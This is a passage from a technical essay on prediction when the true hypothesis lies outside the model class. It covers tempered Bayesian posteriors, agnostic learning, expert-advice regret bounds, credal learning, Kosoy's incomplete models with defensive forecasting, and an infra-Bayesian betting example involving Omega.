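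Statisticians haven't settled on such a standard. Many of the methods Jewson reviews are designed to give 95% posterior intervals that contain the target value in about 95% of repeated samples. A single η generally can't achieve this for several parameters at once. In *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, Onizuka (2026) derives a formula for η that can give wider intervals than an existing rule, which reduces overconfidence.

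Some ways of choosing η from data fail badly. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated a regression that omits a relevant input, with up to 5,000 observations. SafeBayes settled near a constant rate, but a common Bayesian form of cross-validation drove η towards zero roughly as fast as 1/n. The total weight of the data then stays about the same as n grows, so the learner effectively stops learning.

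Even a well-chosen rate has limits. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once the posterior concentrates, every η in a fixed positive range gives nearly the same predictions. This is compatible with the uneven-noise experiment, where the standard posterior hasn't yet concentrated on the best hypothesis. Tempering can help the posterior concentrate there, but it can't make that hypothesis true. In the regression, even the best hypothesis assigns noise to the easy points and too little noise to all the others.

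Economists often want something other than the closest hypothesis. A medical treatment has some average effect whether or not the researcher's model of the trial is right, and the closest hypothesis may get that effect wrong. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, judge an estimator by

max over θ and P of { expected loss under P − c_θ(P) },

where θ is the true value of the quantity, P is any distribution the data might really have, and c_θ(P) is a penalty for how implausible P is if θ is true. The best estimator makes this maximum as small as possible. (The preferences behind such criteria belong to a later case, on planning for the worst.)

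The penalty reflects how the researcher distrusts the model. One option is to allow a set of distributions without penalty and exclude all others. If two teams ran the trial and the researcher trusts only the first, they can require the first team's data to follow the model and leave the second team's unrestricted. Another option is to allow every distribution but penalize each by its divergence from the model. Andrews and colleagues propose penalizing divergence and also placing firm constraints on whatever the researcher is sure of.

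They find that for squared error, with no such constraints, the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate is still optimal in large samples. Under certain constraints, such as limits on how much particular sample averages can vary, the estimate needs a linear correction. So accounting for misspecification doesn't always require changing the estimate. But because this result is about large samples, it offers little assurance when fitting 50 coefficients to 100 points.

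### Checking and enlarging the model

An orthodox Bayesian can reply that the learner should not have kept this model. George Box, Andrew Gelman and others treat model checking as part of Bayesian practice. They compare the model's predictions with the data, and change or enlarge the model if the two disagree. Here a plot of the errors would show at once that half the points have no noise. The statistician could then let the noise variance depend on the inputs and go back to conditioning at η = 1.

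For this regression the reply seems right, because the fault is visible, the larger class is easy to write down, and standard Bayes works well when the class is correct. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that checking the model is crucial when the goal is to understand the data. They suggest SafeBayes as one check, since a chosen rate far below 1 is a sign that something is wrong with the model.

They consider the reply incomplete when a model is plainly false but contains a good predictor. Examples include simple spam filters and language models that assume each word depends only on the previous three. Nobody expects to enlarge these into true descriptions of how people write, and the immediate task is to find the best predictor available. A partial enlargement may not remove the danger either. Making the regression class convex would rule out hypercompression, but it would mean admitting every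 mixture of bell curves at every point, which Grünwald and van Ommen call impractical. Jewson adds that flexible models can require a lot of computation and be hard to interpret, and that even very complex ones may be misspecified.

Checking the model and enlarging the class is therefore enough when the data reveal the fault, someone can describe what is missing, and the learner has the resources to use the larger class. Tempering requires less, but the guarantees behind SafeBayes assume independent observations from one fixed distribution. The coin with ever longer runs violates that assumption, and it has no closest bias for the learner to find at any learning rate.

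## Predicting as well as the best of several forecasters

A learner whose model class doesn't contain the truth can still try to predict nearly as well as the best member of the class. Since about 1990, much of the work in learning theory has pursued this goal instead of trying to find the truth. The strongest guarantees of this kind assume nothing about where the data come from, so learners can reach the goal even on the coin with ever longer runs.

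### Agnostic learning

Suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate rules for telling spam from ordinary mail. Someone draws n messages independently from one unknown distribution and labels them, and the learner picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on them. A rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new message from the same distribution. In the standard realizable model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, at least one of the candidate rules has zero error. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, pick a rule whose error is at most ε.

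David Haussler generalized this model in 1992 so that the labels no longer had to follow any rule in the class. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, named the new goal, using a word whose root means "not known". Whatever the distribution, an agnostic learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, pick a rule that satisfies

error(rule) ≤ (lowest error of any rule in the class) + ε.

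Dropping realizability makes learning slower. With |H| rules in the class, the standard bounds on how many examples are enough are ln(|H|/δ)/ε in the realizable case and 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² in the agnostic case. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), they give:

| Rules | ε | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 199 | 8,478 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 397 | 33,910 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 337 | 14,004 |

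In the realizable case, a single mistake rules out a candidate. A rule with an error above 5% classifies n messages without a mistake with probability at most 0.95ⁿ, so even with 1,000 such rules, the chance that any survives 199 messages is below 5%. In the agnostic case, every rule may make mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates. Telling 20% from 25%, for example, requires estimating each to within 2.5 percentage points. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving ε takes four times as many messages instead of twice as many. The size of the class matters much less, because the number of messages needed grows only with its logarithm.

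These bounds don't include the computation needed to find the best rule, which can be the harder problem. Kearns and colleagues proved that efficient agnostic learning is at least as hard as efficient realizable learning when an adversary corrupts a share of the examples comparable to ε. Researchers could do the latter only for very limited classes. The paper also gave evidence that agnostic learning is intractable for conjunctions, which are rules such as "mentions a prize and comes from an unknown sender", even though conjunctions are easy to learn when one of them is exactly right.

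### Ten forecasters and any sequence at all

Agnostic learning in this form still assumes independent examples from one distribution. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) present a theory that drops this assumption too, and they trace the theory to work by Blackwell, Hannan and Robbins in the 1950s. The sequence of outcomes may come from any mechanism, even one that reacts to the learner. Before each outcome, a group of forecasters announces predictions, and the learner combines them into its own. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the forecaster with the lowest total loss on the same sequence.

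Suppose ten forecasters each call heads or tails before every toss, and the learner knows that one of them is never wrong, but not which one. The halving algorithm follows the majority of the forecasters who have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of these forecasters were wrong too, and the algorithm drops the ones who were. The first mistake leaves at most five forecasters, the second at most two, and the third only the perfect one. The learner therefore makes at most three mistakes, however long the sequence. This is the realizable case, and the algorithm amounts to conditioning with ten hypotheses that are each certain about every toss.

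If no forecaster is perfect, the algorithm may eventually drop them all. A safer method is to shrink a forecaster's weight after each mistake and follow the weighted majority. If each mistake halves the weight, the learner makes at most about 2.4 times as many mistakes as the best forecaster, plus eight.

A learner that calls heads or tails by a fixed rule can't get this factor below two. The tosser who cheats can make every call wrong, but if one forecaster always says heads and another always says tails, one of them is right at least half the time. The learner does better by giving a probability of heads. Its loss on each toss is then the distance between that probability and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. This is also the chance of a mistake for a learner that calls heads at random with that probability. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues,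 1997) uses expected mistakes of this kind to compare a learner with the best forecaster on an arbitrary sequence of bits.

The method of exponential weights gives each forecaster the weight

e^(−η × its total loss so far),

where η is a learning rate, and predicts with the weighted average of their forecasts. The proof that this works follows the total weight of all N forecasters. It starts at N, and after T rounds it is still at least e^(−ηL*), the weight of the best forecaster, whose total loss is L*. In a round where the learner loses ℓ, the total weight gets multiplied by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). If the learner's total loss is L, then

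e^(−ηL*) ≤ N e^(−ηL + η²T/8), and so L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). For ten forecasters and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the regret is at most about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 0.001 per round.

If T isn't known in advance, the learner can lower η over time, which roughly doubles the limit on its regret, to 215. If the best forecaster's total loss is known to be only 100, the learner can choose an η that keeps its regret below 24. But no method can guarantee regret much below 107 on every sequence. If the coin is fair and all ten forecasters guess at random, any learner loses 5,000 on average, while the luckiest forecaster loses about 77 less.

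Suppose one of the ten forecasters always predicts that the next flip will repeat the last. On the coin with ever longer runs, this forecaster makes at most 14 mistakes in 10,000 flips, so the learner's total loss is at most about 121, compared with 5,000 for someone who always says 1/2.

### What conditioning guarantees on every sequence

Let the forecasters give probabilities, and let the loss be −ln of the probability given to what happened. If η = 1, each forecaster's weight is then the probability it gave to the whole sequence so far, which is its likelihood. The weights are the posterior from an even prior, so conditioning is a special case of exponential weights. (Lower rates give the tempered posteriors of the previous case.)

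With a prior of 1/N on each forecaster, the earlier bound for a learner with a low prior on the truth holds relative to every forecaster, right or wrong. If P(x) is the learner's probability for a whole sequence x and Pᵢ(x) is one forecaster's, then

−ln P(x) ≤ −ln Pᵢ(x) + ln N.

With ten forecasters the regret is at most ln 10, or about 2.3, however many flips there are. This is because, under this loss, each round multiplies the total weight by exactly the probability the learner gave to the outcome, so no round adds the extra η²/8.

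Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2001), in *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors*, note that this kind of regret is closely related to data compression. A forecaster that gives a sequence probability p can be used to encode it in about log₂(1/p) bits, so the mixture's encoding is only about 3.3 bits longer than the encoding from the best of the ten.

For large classes, ln N often overestimates the regret. *The Universality Lens* (2025) shows that a mixture's regret depends on the combined prior probability of all the hypotheses close to the truth, not on the size of the class. If 100,000 out of a million equally weighted hypotheses predict almost as well as the truth, the regret is about ln 10 (2.3) instead of ln 1,000,000 (13.8). The paper offers this as an explanation of why neural networks can predict well with far more parameters than training examples.

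Laplace's rule has a similar guarantee, although its prior covers infinitely many biases. After any sequence of T flips, its logarithmic loss is at most ln(T + 1) more than that of the best fixed bias in hindsight. On the first 31 flips of the coin with ever longer runs, the best bias is 21/31, which gives the sequence a probability of about one in 290 million. Laplace's rule gave it one in 1.4 billion, so the regret is 1.6, well under the limit of ln 32, or about 3.5. The rule predicted badly despite this low regret because every fixed bias predicts this sequence badly.

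So conditioning has a guarantee even without a grain of truth. Someone who scores forecasts by logarithmic loss, and only wants to match the best hypothesis on the list, can simply condition. But the learner may need something other than a good logarithmic loss. In the regression with uneven noise, the mixture had an excellent logarithmic loss but a poor squared error.

The learner that refused every ticket on the coin with bias 0.6 gave up an average profit of 50 over 1,000 flips, even though it stayed within ln 3 of its best hypothesis in logarithmic loss. A learner can instead apply exponential weights to the profits. With one adviser who always buys and another who never does, it buys a fraction of a ticket equal to the first adviser's share of the weight. Its regret is at most √(1,000 ln 2 / 2), or about 19, so it earns at least 31 on average without having to find out the coin's bias.

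Conditioning also has trouble with some infinite classes, where no prior can give every competitor a positive probability. This does little harm in the realizable case. According to *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, for any given predictor, some Bayesian predictor matches it up to a term that grows like the logarithm of the number of observations. For the nonrealizable case, *Things Bayes can't do* showed that on some of these classes every prior fails.

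### When low regret is not enough

The best member of the class may be bad. If the best of the 1,000 spam rules is wrong 45% of the time, learning from 8,478 messages guarantees only an error rate of at most 50%, which a coin toss would match.

The limit on regret grows slowly with the number of forecasters. Over 10,000 rounds, going from ten forecasters to a billion raises it from 107 to 322. But the learner has to run them all, and they might all predict badly. The tosser who cheats makes the learner lose at least 1/2 on every toss, or at least 5,000 in total. Since the learner's regret is at most 322, every one of the billion forecasters must have lost at least 4,678.

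Another weakness is that one forecaster may be good in the first half of a sequence and another in the second, so that neither is good overall. The learner can add compound forecasters that follow one of the ten and later switch to another. With one switch at any point in 10,000 rounds there are about 900,000 of these, and the limit on regret becomes 262. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's book has a chapter on shortcuts for very large groups of forecasters. (Forecasters that speak only on some rounds come up in the next case.)

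All these methods require the learner to see how every forecaster would have done. But the firm that couldn't settle on a price sees only the sales at the price it charges. It can still do nearly as well as if it had always charged the better price by sometimes picking a price at random, although its regret will be larger.

The comparison loses its meaning when actions change what happens later. Suppose a lake is either full or depleted each year. Heavy fishing earns 5 from a full lake and 1 from a depleted one, while light fishing earns 3 from a full lake and 0 from a depleted one. The lake starts full, and afterwards it is full only if the crew fished lightly the year before. A crew that fishes heavily for 100 years earns 5 + 99 = 104. If the lake's condition each year is held fixed, light fishing would have earned only 3 in total, so the crew has no regret. Yet a crew that fished lightly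 from the start would have earned 300. A learner using exponential weights would come to favor heavy fishing, because it earns more every year, whatever the state of the lake.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi acknowledged the problem in 2006. Their framework has no states, such as a full or depleted lake, that would let a decision affect later rounds. They said this had so far prevented a general theory of prediction and sequential decisions. The traffic light case uses a different benchmark, the best worst-case reward a policy can achieve.

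### Training data from several distributions

A learner may have reason not to treat its data as arbitrary without knowing enough to assume a single distribution. For example, it might have to learn a diagnostic rule from the records of several hospitals whose patients differ. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana et al., 2024) uses the data sets to build a credal set and assumes that the next hospital's distribution belongs to it. One way to build the set is to fit a distribution to each hospital's data, let a small share of the probability, say 5%, be distributed in any way, and include all mixtures of the results.

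The theory includes proven error bounds for realizable and agnostic learning, with the classical bounds as special cases. The credal set helps because the learner has to guard only against rules that are bad under at least one of the set's extreme members, meaning members that are not mixtures of others. If only 50 of the 1,000 rules are bad in this way, the number of examples needed in the realizable case falls from 199 to 139, which is a modest reduction for such a strong assumption. If the learner picks a rule using one hospital's data and then applies it at another, the error bound rises by at most the diameter of the credal set, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two members give to the same event.

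All this depends on the credal set containing the next distribution, and Caprio and colleagues leave any guarantee of that to future work. The assumption is weaker than realizability in the usual sense, but it can easily fail. In one of their constructions, the lower limit on an outcome's probability is its smallest nonzero frequency across the data sets. In their example, the first data set has three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the second has six 5s and two 6s. The number 4 gets a lower limit of 1/3 but never occurs in the second data set, so the credal set excludes that data set's frequencies.

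Cuzzolin (2024), in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, pursues the more demanding goal of low error under every distribution in the set at once. It is then unclear what realizability should mean. If it means that some rule is perfect under at least one distribution in the set, the classical proof fails, because the training data may come from a different distribution under which that rule makes mistakes. A single mistake therefore no longer rules a candidate out. Cuzzolin proposes instead that every distribution must have a perfect rule, not necessarily the same one, which repairs that step. The proof is only a sketch, and Cuzzolin leaves infinite and nonrealizable classes to later work.

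## A sequence that is only half predictable, and Kosoy's incomplete models

Agnostic learners and combined forecasters do without a true hypothesis by aiming to match the best one available. But a learner may also know something that is exactly true and covers only part of what it observes. Take a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it:

00 11 00 00 11 00 …

The first bit of each pair follows no pattern that the learner can express, and the second bit copies the first. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Marcus Hutter remarked that any child would soon notice the copying and predict the second bits perfectly. He didn't know whether the most powerful idealized Bayesian predictor would do the same.

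### Why a complete distribution has to guess

A probability distribution over sequences gives a probability to every bit, including bits the learner knows nothing about. The hypothesis "the first bit of each pair is a fair coin toss, and the second copies it" is right about the copying, but it also includes a guess about the first bits, and conditioning scores the hypothesis on both.

Suppose that each first bit is a 1 with probability 0.95, and that the learner's only other hypothesis is that every bit is independently a 1 with probability 0.95. The copying hypothesis loses one bit of predictive accuracy on the first half of each pair and nothing on the second. The independent hypothesis loses about 0.29 bits on each half, or 0.57 per pair. After 100 pairs, the odds in favour of the independent hypothesis are typically trillions to one. From then on, whenever a pair opens with a 0, the learner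 assigns a 95% chance to a 1 coming next, although the next bit is always a 0.

The learner could prevent this by including two hypotheses for each account of the first bits, one with copying and one without. The evidence for copying would then no longer depend on the first bits. This is easy for one rule, but each further rule doubles the number of hypotheses.

Solomonoff induction, the predictor Hutter had in mind, goes as far as possible in this direction by considering every program that could generate the sequence, with more weight on shorter programs. This makes it uncomputable. Its standard guarantee requires the whole sequence to come from a computable distribution, and the first bits may violate that. Still, *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proved that the predictor's probability for the copied bits tends to 1, and that the same holds for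 any computable pattern in an otherwise unstructured sequence. The result requires rescaling the predictor's raw probabilities of 0 and 1, which add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. Without rescaling, its probability for the copied bits can fail to converge to 1.

That proof relied on an unpublished theorem and gave no rate of convergence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) supply rates in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. The predictor's error is the probability it gives to the wrong bit. On the bits that a pattern fixes, the sum of the squared errors has a finite limit, which grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. The sum of the unsquared errors has no such limit for some patterns, although it has one when the entire sequence is computable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate why partial patterns matter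 with a classifier that tells black-and-white films from colour films. The rule should be easy to learn, but any realistic distribution over film files might be very complex.

So a learner using a class of complete distributions can learn the predictable half of a sequence if the class is large enough. Kosoy instead lets a hypothesis leave the other half unspecified.

### A hypothesis with gaps

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. For the copied bits, the set is

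M = { μ : μ(x₂ₖ = x₂ₖ₋₁) = 1 for k = 1, 2, 3, … }.

The model contains every distribution under which the second bit of each pair is certain to copy the first, with no constraint on the first bits. They might be fair tosses, all 1s, or the coin with ever longer runs. The set is convex because a mixture of two distributions that make copying certain also makes it certain. A ticket that pays 1 if the second bit of a pair copies the first has a lower expectation of 1. Because the first bits are unconstrained, a ticket that pays 1 if the first bit is 1 has a lower expectation of 0, and so does a ticket that pays 1 if it is 0.

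A model can also constrain probabilities without fixing them. In another of Kosoy's examples, each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and each value always has a probability of at least 0.1. This fits any process observed through a sensor that has a 30% chance of reporting one of the three values uniformly at random instead of the process's state. The noise alone gives each value a probability of 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, and the process determines how the other 0.7 is divided. For example, if the process is in state 0 with probability 4/7 and state 1 with probability 3/7, the learner observes 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A learner could know how noisy the sensor is while knowing nothing about the process.

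### One forecaster for every model on the list

Kosoy's main theorem concerns any countable set H of incomplete models, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. It establishes that there is a single forecaster F such that for every model M in H and every distribution μ in M, if μ is the truth, then with probability one

dₙ( Fₙ(x₁, …, xₙ), Mₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) ) → 0.

Here Fₙ is the forecast after n observations, a probability distribution over the entire future, and Mₙ is the model after updating on the same observations. If there are only finitely many possible observations, we can obtain Mₙ by taking every member of M that gave the history a positive probability, conditioning it on that history, and adding any limits of the results. The distance from Fₙ to the nearest member of Mₙ is dₙ.

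The forecaster doesn't need to know which models are true, and if the truth satisfies several of them, the forecasts converge to each one. The truth may even depend on the forecasts. For example, the cheating tosser could choose the first bit of every pair based on the forecasts, and the forecaster would still learn that the second bit copies the first.

Kosoy measures distance with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which is nearly the same as the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one heap of probability into another. For two distributions μ and ν it is

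d(μ, ν) = sup over f of ( E_μ[f] − E_ν[f] ),

where f ranges over payoffs whose largest absolute value and steepest slope add up to at most 1. The slope depends on which sequences count as close together. In the copying example, two futures are 1 apart if they differ in the next observation, 1/2 apart if they first differ in the one after that, then 1/4, and so on. A payoff that depends only on the distant future can therefore vary only slightly, and mistakes about it hardly matter.

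This scale has to restart after every observation. On a fixed scale, all sequences with the same first n observations would soon be very close together, so any forecast that agreed with the past would count as accurate. Kosoy also allows other scales, and the choice roughly determines how far ahead the forecasts must be reliable.

Merging of opinions is more demanding, because it requires the forecast to be right about every event, however far in the future. Suppose that after n observations, a forecaster gives each later pair an independent chance of 1 − 1/n of copying. The forecast's distance from M shrinks to zero, as Kosoy's theorem requires. Yet the forecaster always gives probability zero to the event "every later pair copies", which is certain to happen, so its opinions never merge with the truth. Kosoy's theorem guarantees only that for each fixed k, the forecast probability of copying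 in the k-th pair ahead tends to 1. Kosoy left open whether a similar theorem holds for merging.

### Prices that gamblers can't beat

The proof treats the forecast as a list of prices in a betting market. The price of a ticket is its expected payoff under the forecast, so if the forecast gives copying a probability of 0.8, a ticket that pays 1 on copying costs 0.8.

Kosoy assigns each model a series of gamblers, with tolerances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A gambler bets only when the forecast is further from the model than its tolerance. If the forecast for the noisy sensor gives the value 0 a probability of only 0.05, the gambler buys tickets on 0. These cost 0.05 and have an expected value of at least 0.1 under every distribution in the model, so the gambler can expect a profit without knowing which distribution is true.

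A bet of this kind always exists because the model is convex, a result that follows in general from the Hahn–Banach separation theorem. If a model for one coin toss instead contained only the biases 0.2 and 0.8, and the forecast was 0.5, a ticket on heads would be underpriced under the 0.8 bias and overpriced under the 0.2 bias. No bet on the toss would be profitable under both.

The forecaster must now find prices at which the gamblers together cannot profit. As a simplified example, suppose the market has two gamblers who bet only on whether the second bit of each pair copies the first. At a price of p, the copying gambler buys 1 − p tickets. The other gambler models every bit as a fair, independent toss and so buys 0.5 − p tickets, where a negative number means selling. Total demand is 1.5 − 2p, which is zero at p = 0.75, so the forecaster announces 0.75. At that price, the copying gambler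 buys a quarter of a ticket and the fair-coin gambler sells a quarter, so one wins exactly what the other loses.

Each time a pair copies, the copying gambler gains 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. If the fair-coin gambler started with a budget of 1, it runs out of money after 16 pairs. With only the copying gambler left in the market, demand is zero only at p = 1, so the forecaster gives copying a probability of 1.

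In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proved that a suitable price for a single bit exists whenever demand changes continuously with the price. If demand is zero at some price, the forecaster announces that price. If demand is positive at every price, the forecaster announces 1, and nobody can profit by paying 1 for a ticket that pays at most 1. If demand is negative at every price, the forecaster announces 0.

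Without continuity this can fail. For example, a gambler might buy a ticket on heads whenever it costs less than 1/2 and sell one otherwise. If the tosser who cheats picks the outcomes, this gambler wins at least 1/2 in every round, whatever the price. Kosoy's gamblers avoid jumps in their bets by reducing their stakes smoothly to zero as the forecast approaches the tolerance.

Forecasts of an entire infinite sequence need a more general argument. For each price list μ, Kosoy considers the set of all distributions that give probability one to the sequences on which the gamblers' tickets would pay the most. The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan fixed-point theorem guarantees that some μ belongs to its own set. If the forecaster announces that μ, the gamblers pay as much for their tickets as the tickets could return, so no outcome gives the group a net gain.

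There are infinitely many gamblers, so Kosoy also has to limit how much they can lose. The construction splits each gambler into versions with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and assigns weights that keep the group's total possible loss below about 2.7. Because the group never makes a profit, one gambler's winnings must come from the others' losses. The tenth gambler, whose weight is 1/100, can therefore win at most about 271, and every other gambler has a finite limit too.

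These limits force the forecasts to converge. Suppose that the truth satisfies a model, but the forecast keeps straying from it by clearly more than some gambler's tolerance. That gambler goes on betting forever, and the expected profit on each bet is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. Once the gambler has risked a total of s, the expected profit is proportional to s, while with probability one the effect of bad luck eventually stays below about s^(3/4). The gambler's winnings would therefore grow without limit, which the prices make impossible. So the total amount at risk must be finite, the stakes must dwindle to nothing, and the forecast must end up within the tolerance or arbitrarily close to it. Since this holds for every tolerance, the distance tends to zero. (A bet on the distant future may take a long time to settle, so each gambler waits until earlier bets are nearly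 settled before placing another.)

### Earlier markets and sleeping experts

Kosoy took the market idea from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) requires prices at which no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can reliably make money. Kosoy applied the same principle to random observations instead of logic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, presented this in *New paper* (2018) as a sign that the methods of logical induction are useful for ordinary sequence prediction.

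Defensive forecasting predates Kosoy's work. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits the essential idea to Levin and describes later rediscoveries by Kakade and Foster and by Takemura and colleagues. In 2004 Takemura extended the result from single bits to outcomes in any compact metric space, in a lemma that appears in *Predictions as statements and decisions*. That lemma is close to Kosoy's fixed-point step, so the more original part of Kosoy's proof seems to be using convex sets to generate the gamblers.

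The single-bit method is also easy to run, since a computer can find the right price by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1. Vovk and colleagues tested it on 1,000 random bits, and its forecasts nearly matched those of Laplace's rule. When 1,000 zeros followed, its forecasts fell fairly quickly, whereas Laplace's rule would still put the probability of a 1 at about 1/4 after the last zero. The survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) derives simple algorithms from the same idea for several other problems, including prediction with expert advice.

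Learning theorists had another way to handle the copied bits. In the "sleeping experts" setting, which Freund, Schapire, Singer and Warmuth studied in 1997, a forecaster may skip some rounds, and the learner compares itself with that forecaster only in the others. A forecaster that predicts only the second bit of each pair loses no weight on the first bits, so the learner that dropped the copying hypothesis would have kept this forecaster.

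Kosoy acknowledges that the copying example would be a special case of sleeping experts if only the next observation mattered. Incomplete models also cover forecasts more than one step ahead, and they can leave part of an observation unspecified. For example, if the possible observations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a model can require the next observation to be odd without dividing the probability between 1 and 3. The noisy sensor is another example.

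### How much realizability is left

The truth still has to satisfy some model in H, so Kosoy calls the setting "partially realizable". This requirement is much weaker than having the whole truth in the class, because one correct property is enough. MIRI emphasized that the environment can be at least as complex as the agent predicting it. The theorem allows this, since the copying model includes distributions that no computer could generate. But Kosoy sets aside questions of computation and proves only that the forecaster exists, so the theorem doesn't show that a learner smaller than its environment could carry out the forecasting.

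The theorem still assumes that the property itself holds exactly. If copying fails in one pair in a hundred, the truth is outside M and the theorem guarantees nothing. A forecaster with M as its only model could give copying a probability of 1 forever, because the gambler who bets on copying would have nothing to gain at those odds. A learner using exponential weights would at least be sure to do nearly as well as the copying rule, even though the rule is sometimes wrong.

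The forecaster could add a model for every fraction between 0 and 1, such as one in which the chance of copying is always at least 0.9 and another in which it is always at least 0.95. If the true chance is always 0.99, the truth satisfies every model with a threshold up to 0.99, and the forecasts converge to all of them. But someone still has to think of copying as a possible pattern. The set of all distributions is also an incomplete model. The truth always satisfies it, but converging to it is trivial because every forecast already belongs to it. Incomplete models can therefore weaken the realizability assumption to any degree, but doing so also weakens the guarantee.

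The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. The probability of copying tends to 1, but it could take a thousand pairs or a billion to pass 0.9. By contrast, conditioning and exponential weights both have bounds on the total loss after any number of rounds. The bounds that Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved for Solomonoff induction on the copied bits are also more informative than Kosoy's theorem, although nobody can run that predictor. But Kosoy's theorem covers many patterns that are only probabilistic, while Lattimore and colleagues left open whether their result extends to such patterns.

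The theorem also doesn't address how to act. The forecast is a single distribution, so it must include a probability for the first bit of each pair, but convergence to M doesn't constrain that number, which could be 0.5 or 0.99. A learner that bet on the first bits at those odds would be relying on a guess, just like the one in the complete hypothesis. To avoid this, the learner would have to consider the whole set when it acts and choose by a rule such as maximin, as infra-Bayesianism does. A betting market reappears as an estimator in Appel and Kosoy's 2025 infra-Bayesian regret bounds, which belong to the traffic light case.

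## Bets offered by a better predictor, and planning for the worst case

A forecaster that knows only part of the truth has to fill the gaps with guesses, and a better-informed opponent can bet against those guesses. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses such a game, called "Dutch-booking Bayesians", to argue for holding a set of probability distributions instead of one. A Dutch book is a collection of bets that each look acceptable to the bettor but together lose money whatever happens.

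### Omega's two questions

An agent called Omega has two yes-no questions, and the four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega asks a player one question, and the player may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega is very good at predicting both the true answers and how the player will respond.

Bob is a Bayesian who treats Omega's choice of question as independent of his own answers. He values a bet at 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, so he accepts. But whenever there is a question he will get wrong, Omega asks that one. Suppose he plans to say yes to both:

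| True answer to question 1 | True answer to question 2 | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | +$1.10 |
| yes | no | question 2 | −$1 |
| no | yes | question 1 | −$1 |
| no | no | either | −$1 |

Bob loses an average of $0.475 a round (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475), and every other plan does equally badly. He wins one round in four, so this isn't strictly a Dutch book, but over 100 rounds he loses $47.50 on average, and his chance of coming out ahead is below one in 100,000.

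A subtler view of Omega wouldn't help Bob if he still thought that the choice of question didn't depend on his plans. If he suspected, for example, that Omega prefers to ask question 1 when the answer is no, he would say no to question 1. Whichever question he hears, one of the two answers must seem at least 50% likely to him, so betting on it looks worth at least $0.05.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that contains every way Omega might choose between the questions. Whatever answers she plans, some distribution in the set has Omega choosing against her, so the plan's lower expectation is −$0.475. Declining is worth $0 under every distribution, so she declines under the maximin rule.

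### What else Bob could do

Bayesian theory doesn't require Bob to assume that Omega ignores his plans. He can include the hypothesis that Omega looks for a question he will get wrong, work out the −$0.475 himself and decline. According to Gelb, Bob would then be postulating an odd causal structure, in which his answer seems to influence the truth. If he plans to say yes to both questions and then hears question 1, the chance that yes is correct is only 1/4, but it would be 3/4 if he had planned to say no to both. This isn't very odd, and people consider something similar when they wonder why a stranger is so keen to bet. Bob's plan affects which question he hears, not the answer to it.

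Bob can also learn from his losses. Suppose he starts by assigning 1% probability to a hostile Omega and 99% to one that chooses questions at random. Each loss multiplies the odds of hostility by 1.5, and each win halves them. Betting stops looking worthwhile once the probability of hostility passes about 9.5%, which takes about twenty rounds on average and costs him about $9. This works only because hostility was among his initial hypotheses. If he instead only re-estimated how often the answer is yes, he would eventually switch to saying no, and Omega would foresee the switch.

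Kosoy replies that Bob can't count on having the right hypothesis. As Kosoy said on AXRP, an agent usually can't model something that is modelling it, so Omega's exact method may be too complex for Bob to consider. But against the Omega in this example, Bob needs only the rough and very simple hypothesis that he will lose three bets in four.

The reply is stronger if Omega's behaviour changes. Suppose Omega chooses questions at random for 1,000 rounds and then turns hostile. By then Bob is so sure Omega is harmless that he typically keeps betting for most or all of the next 1,000 rounds, and ends up around $400 down. If Bob added hypotheses on which Omega turns hostile later, he would only have to keep adding more, as with the tosser who cheats.

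Even then, Bob has defences other than a credal set. If Omega accepts fractions of a bet, Bob can use exponential weights to mix two strategies, always betting and always declining. Over 2,000 rounds he can't lose more than about $55 in total, whatever Omega does.

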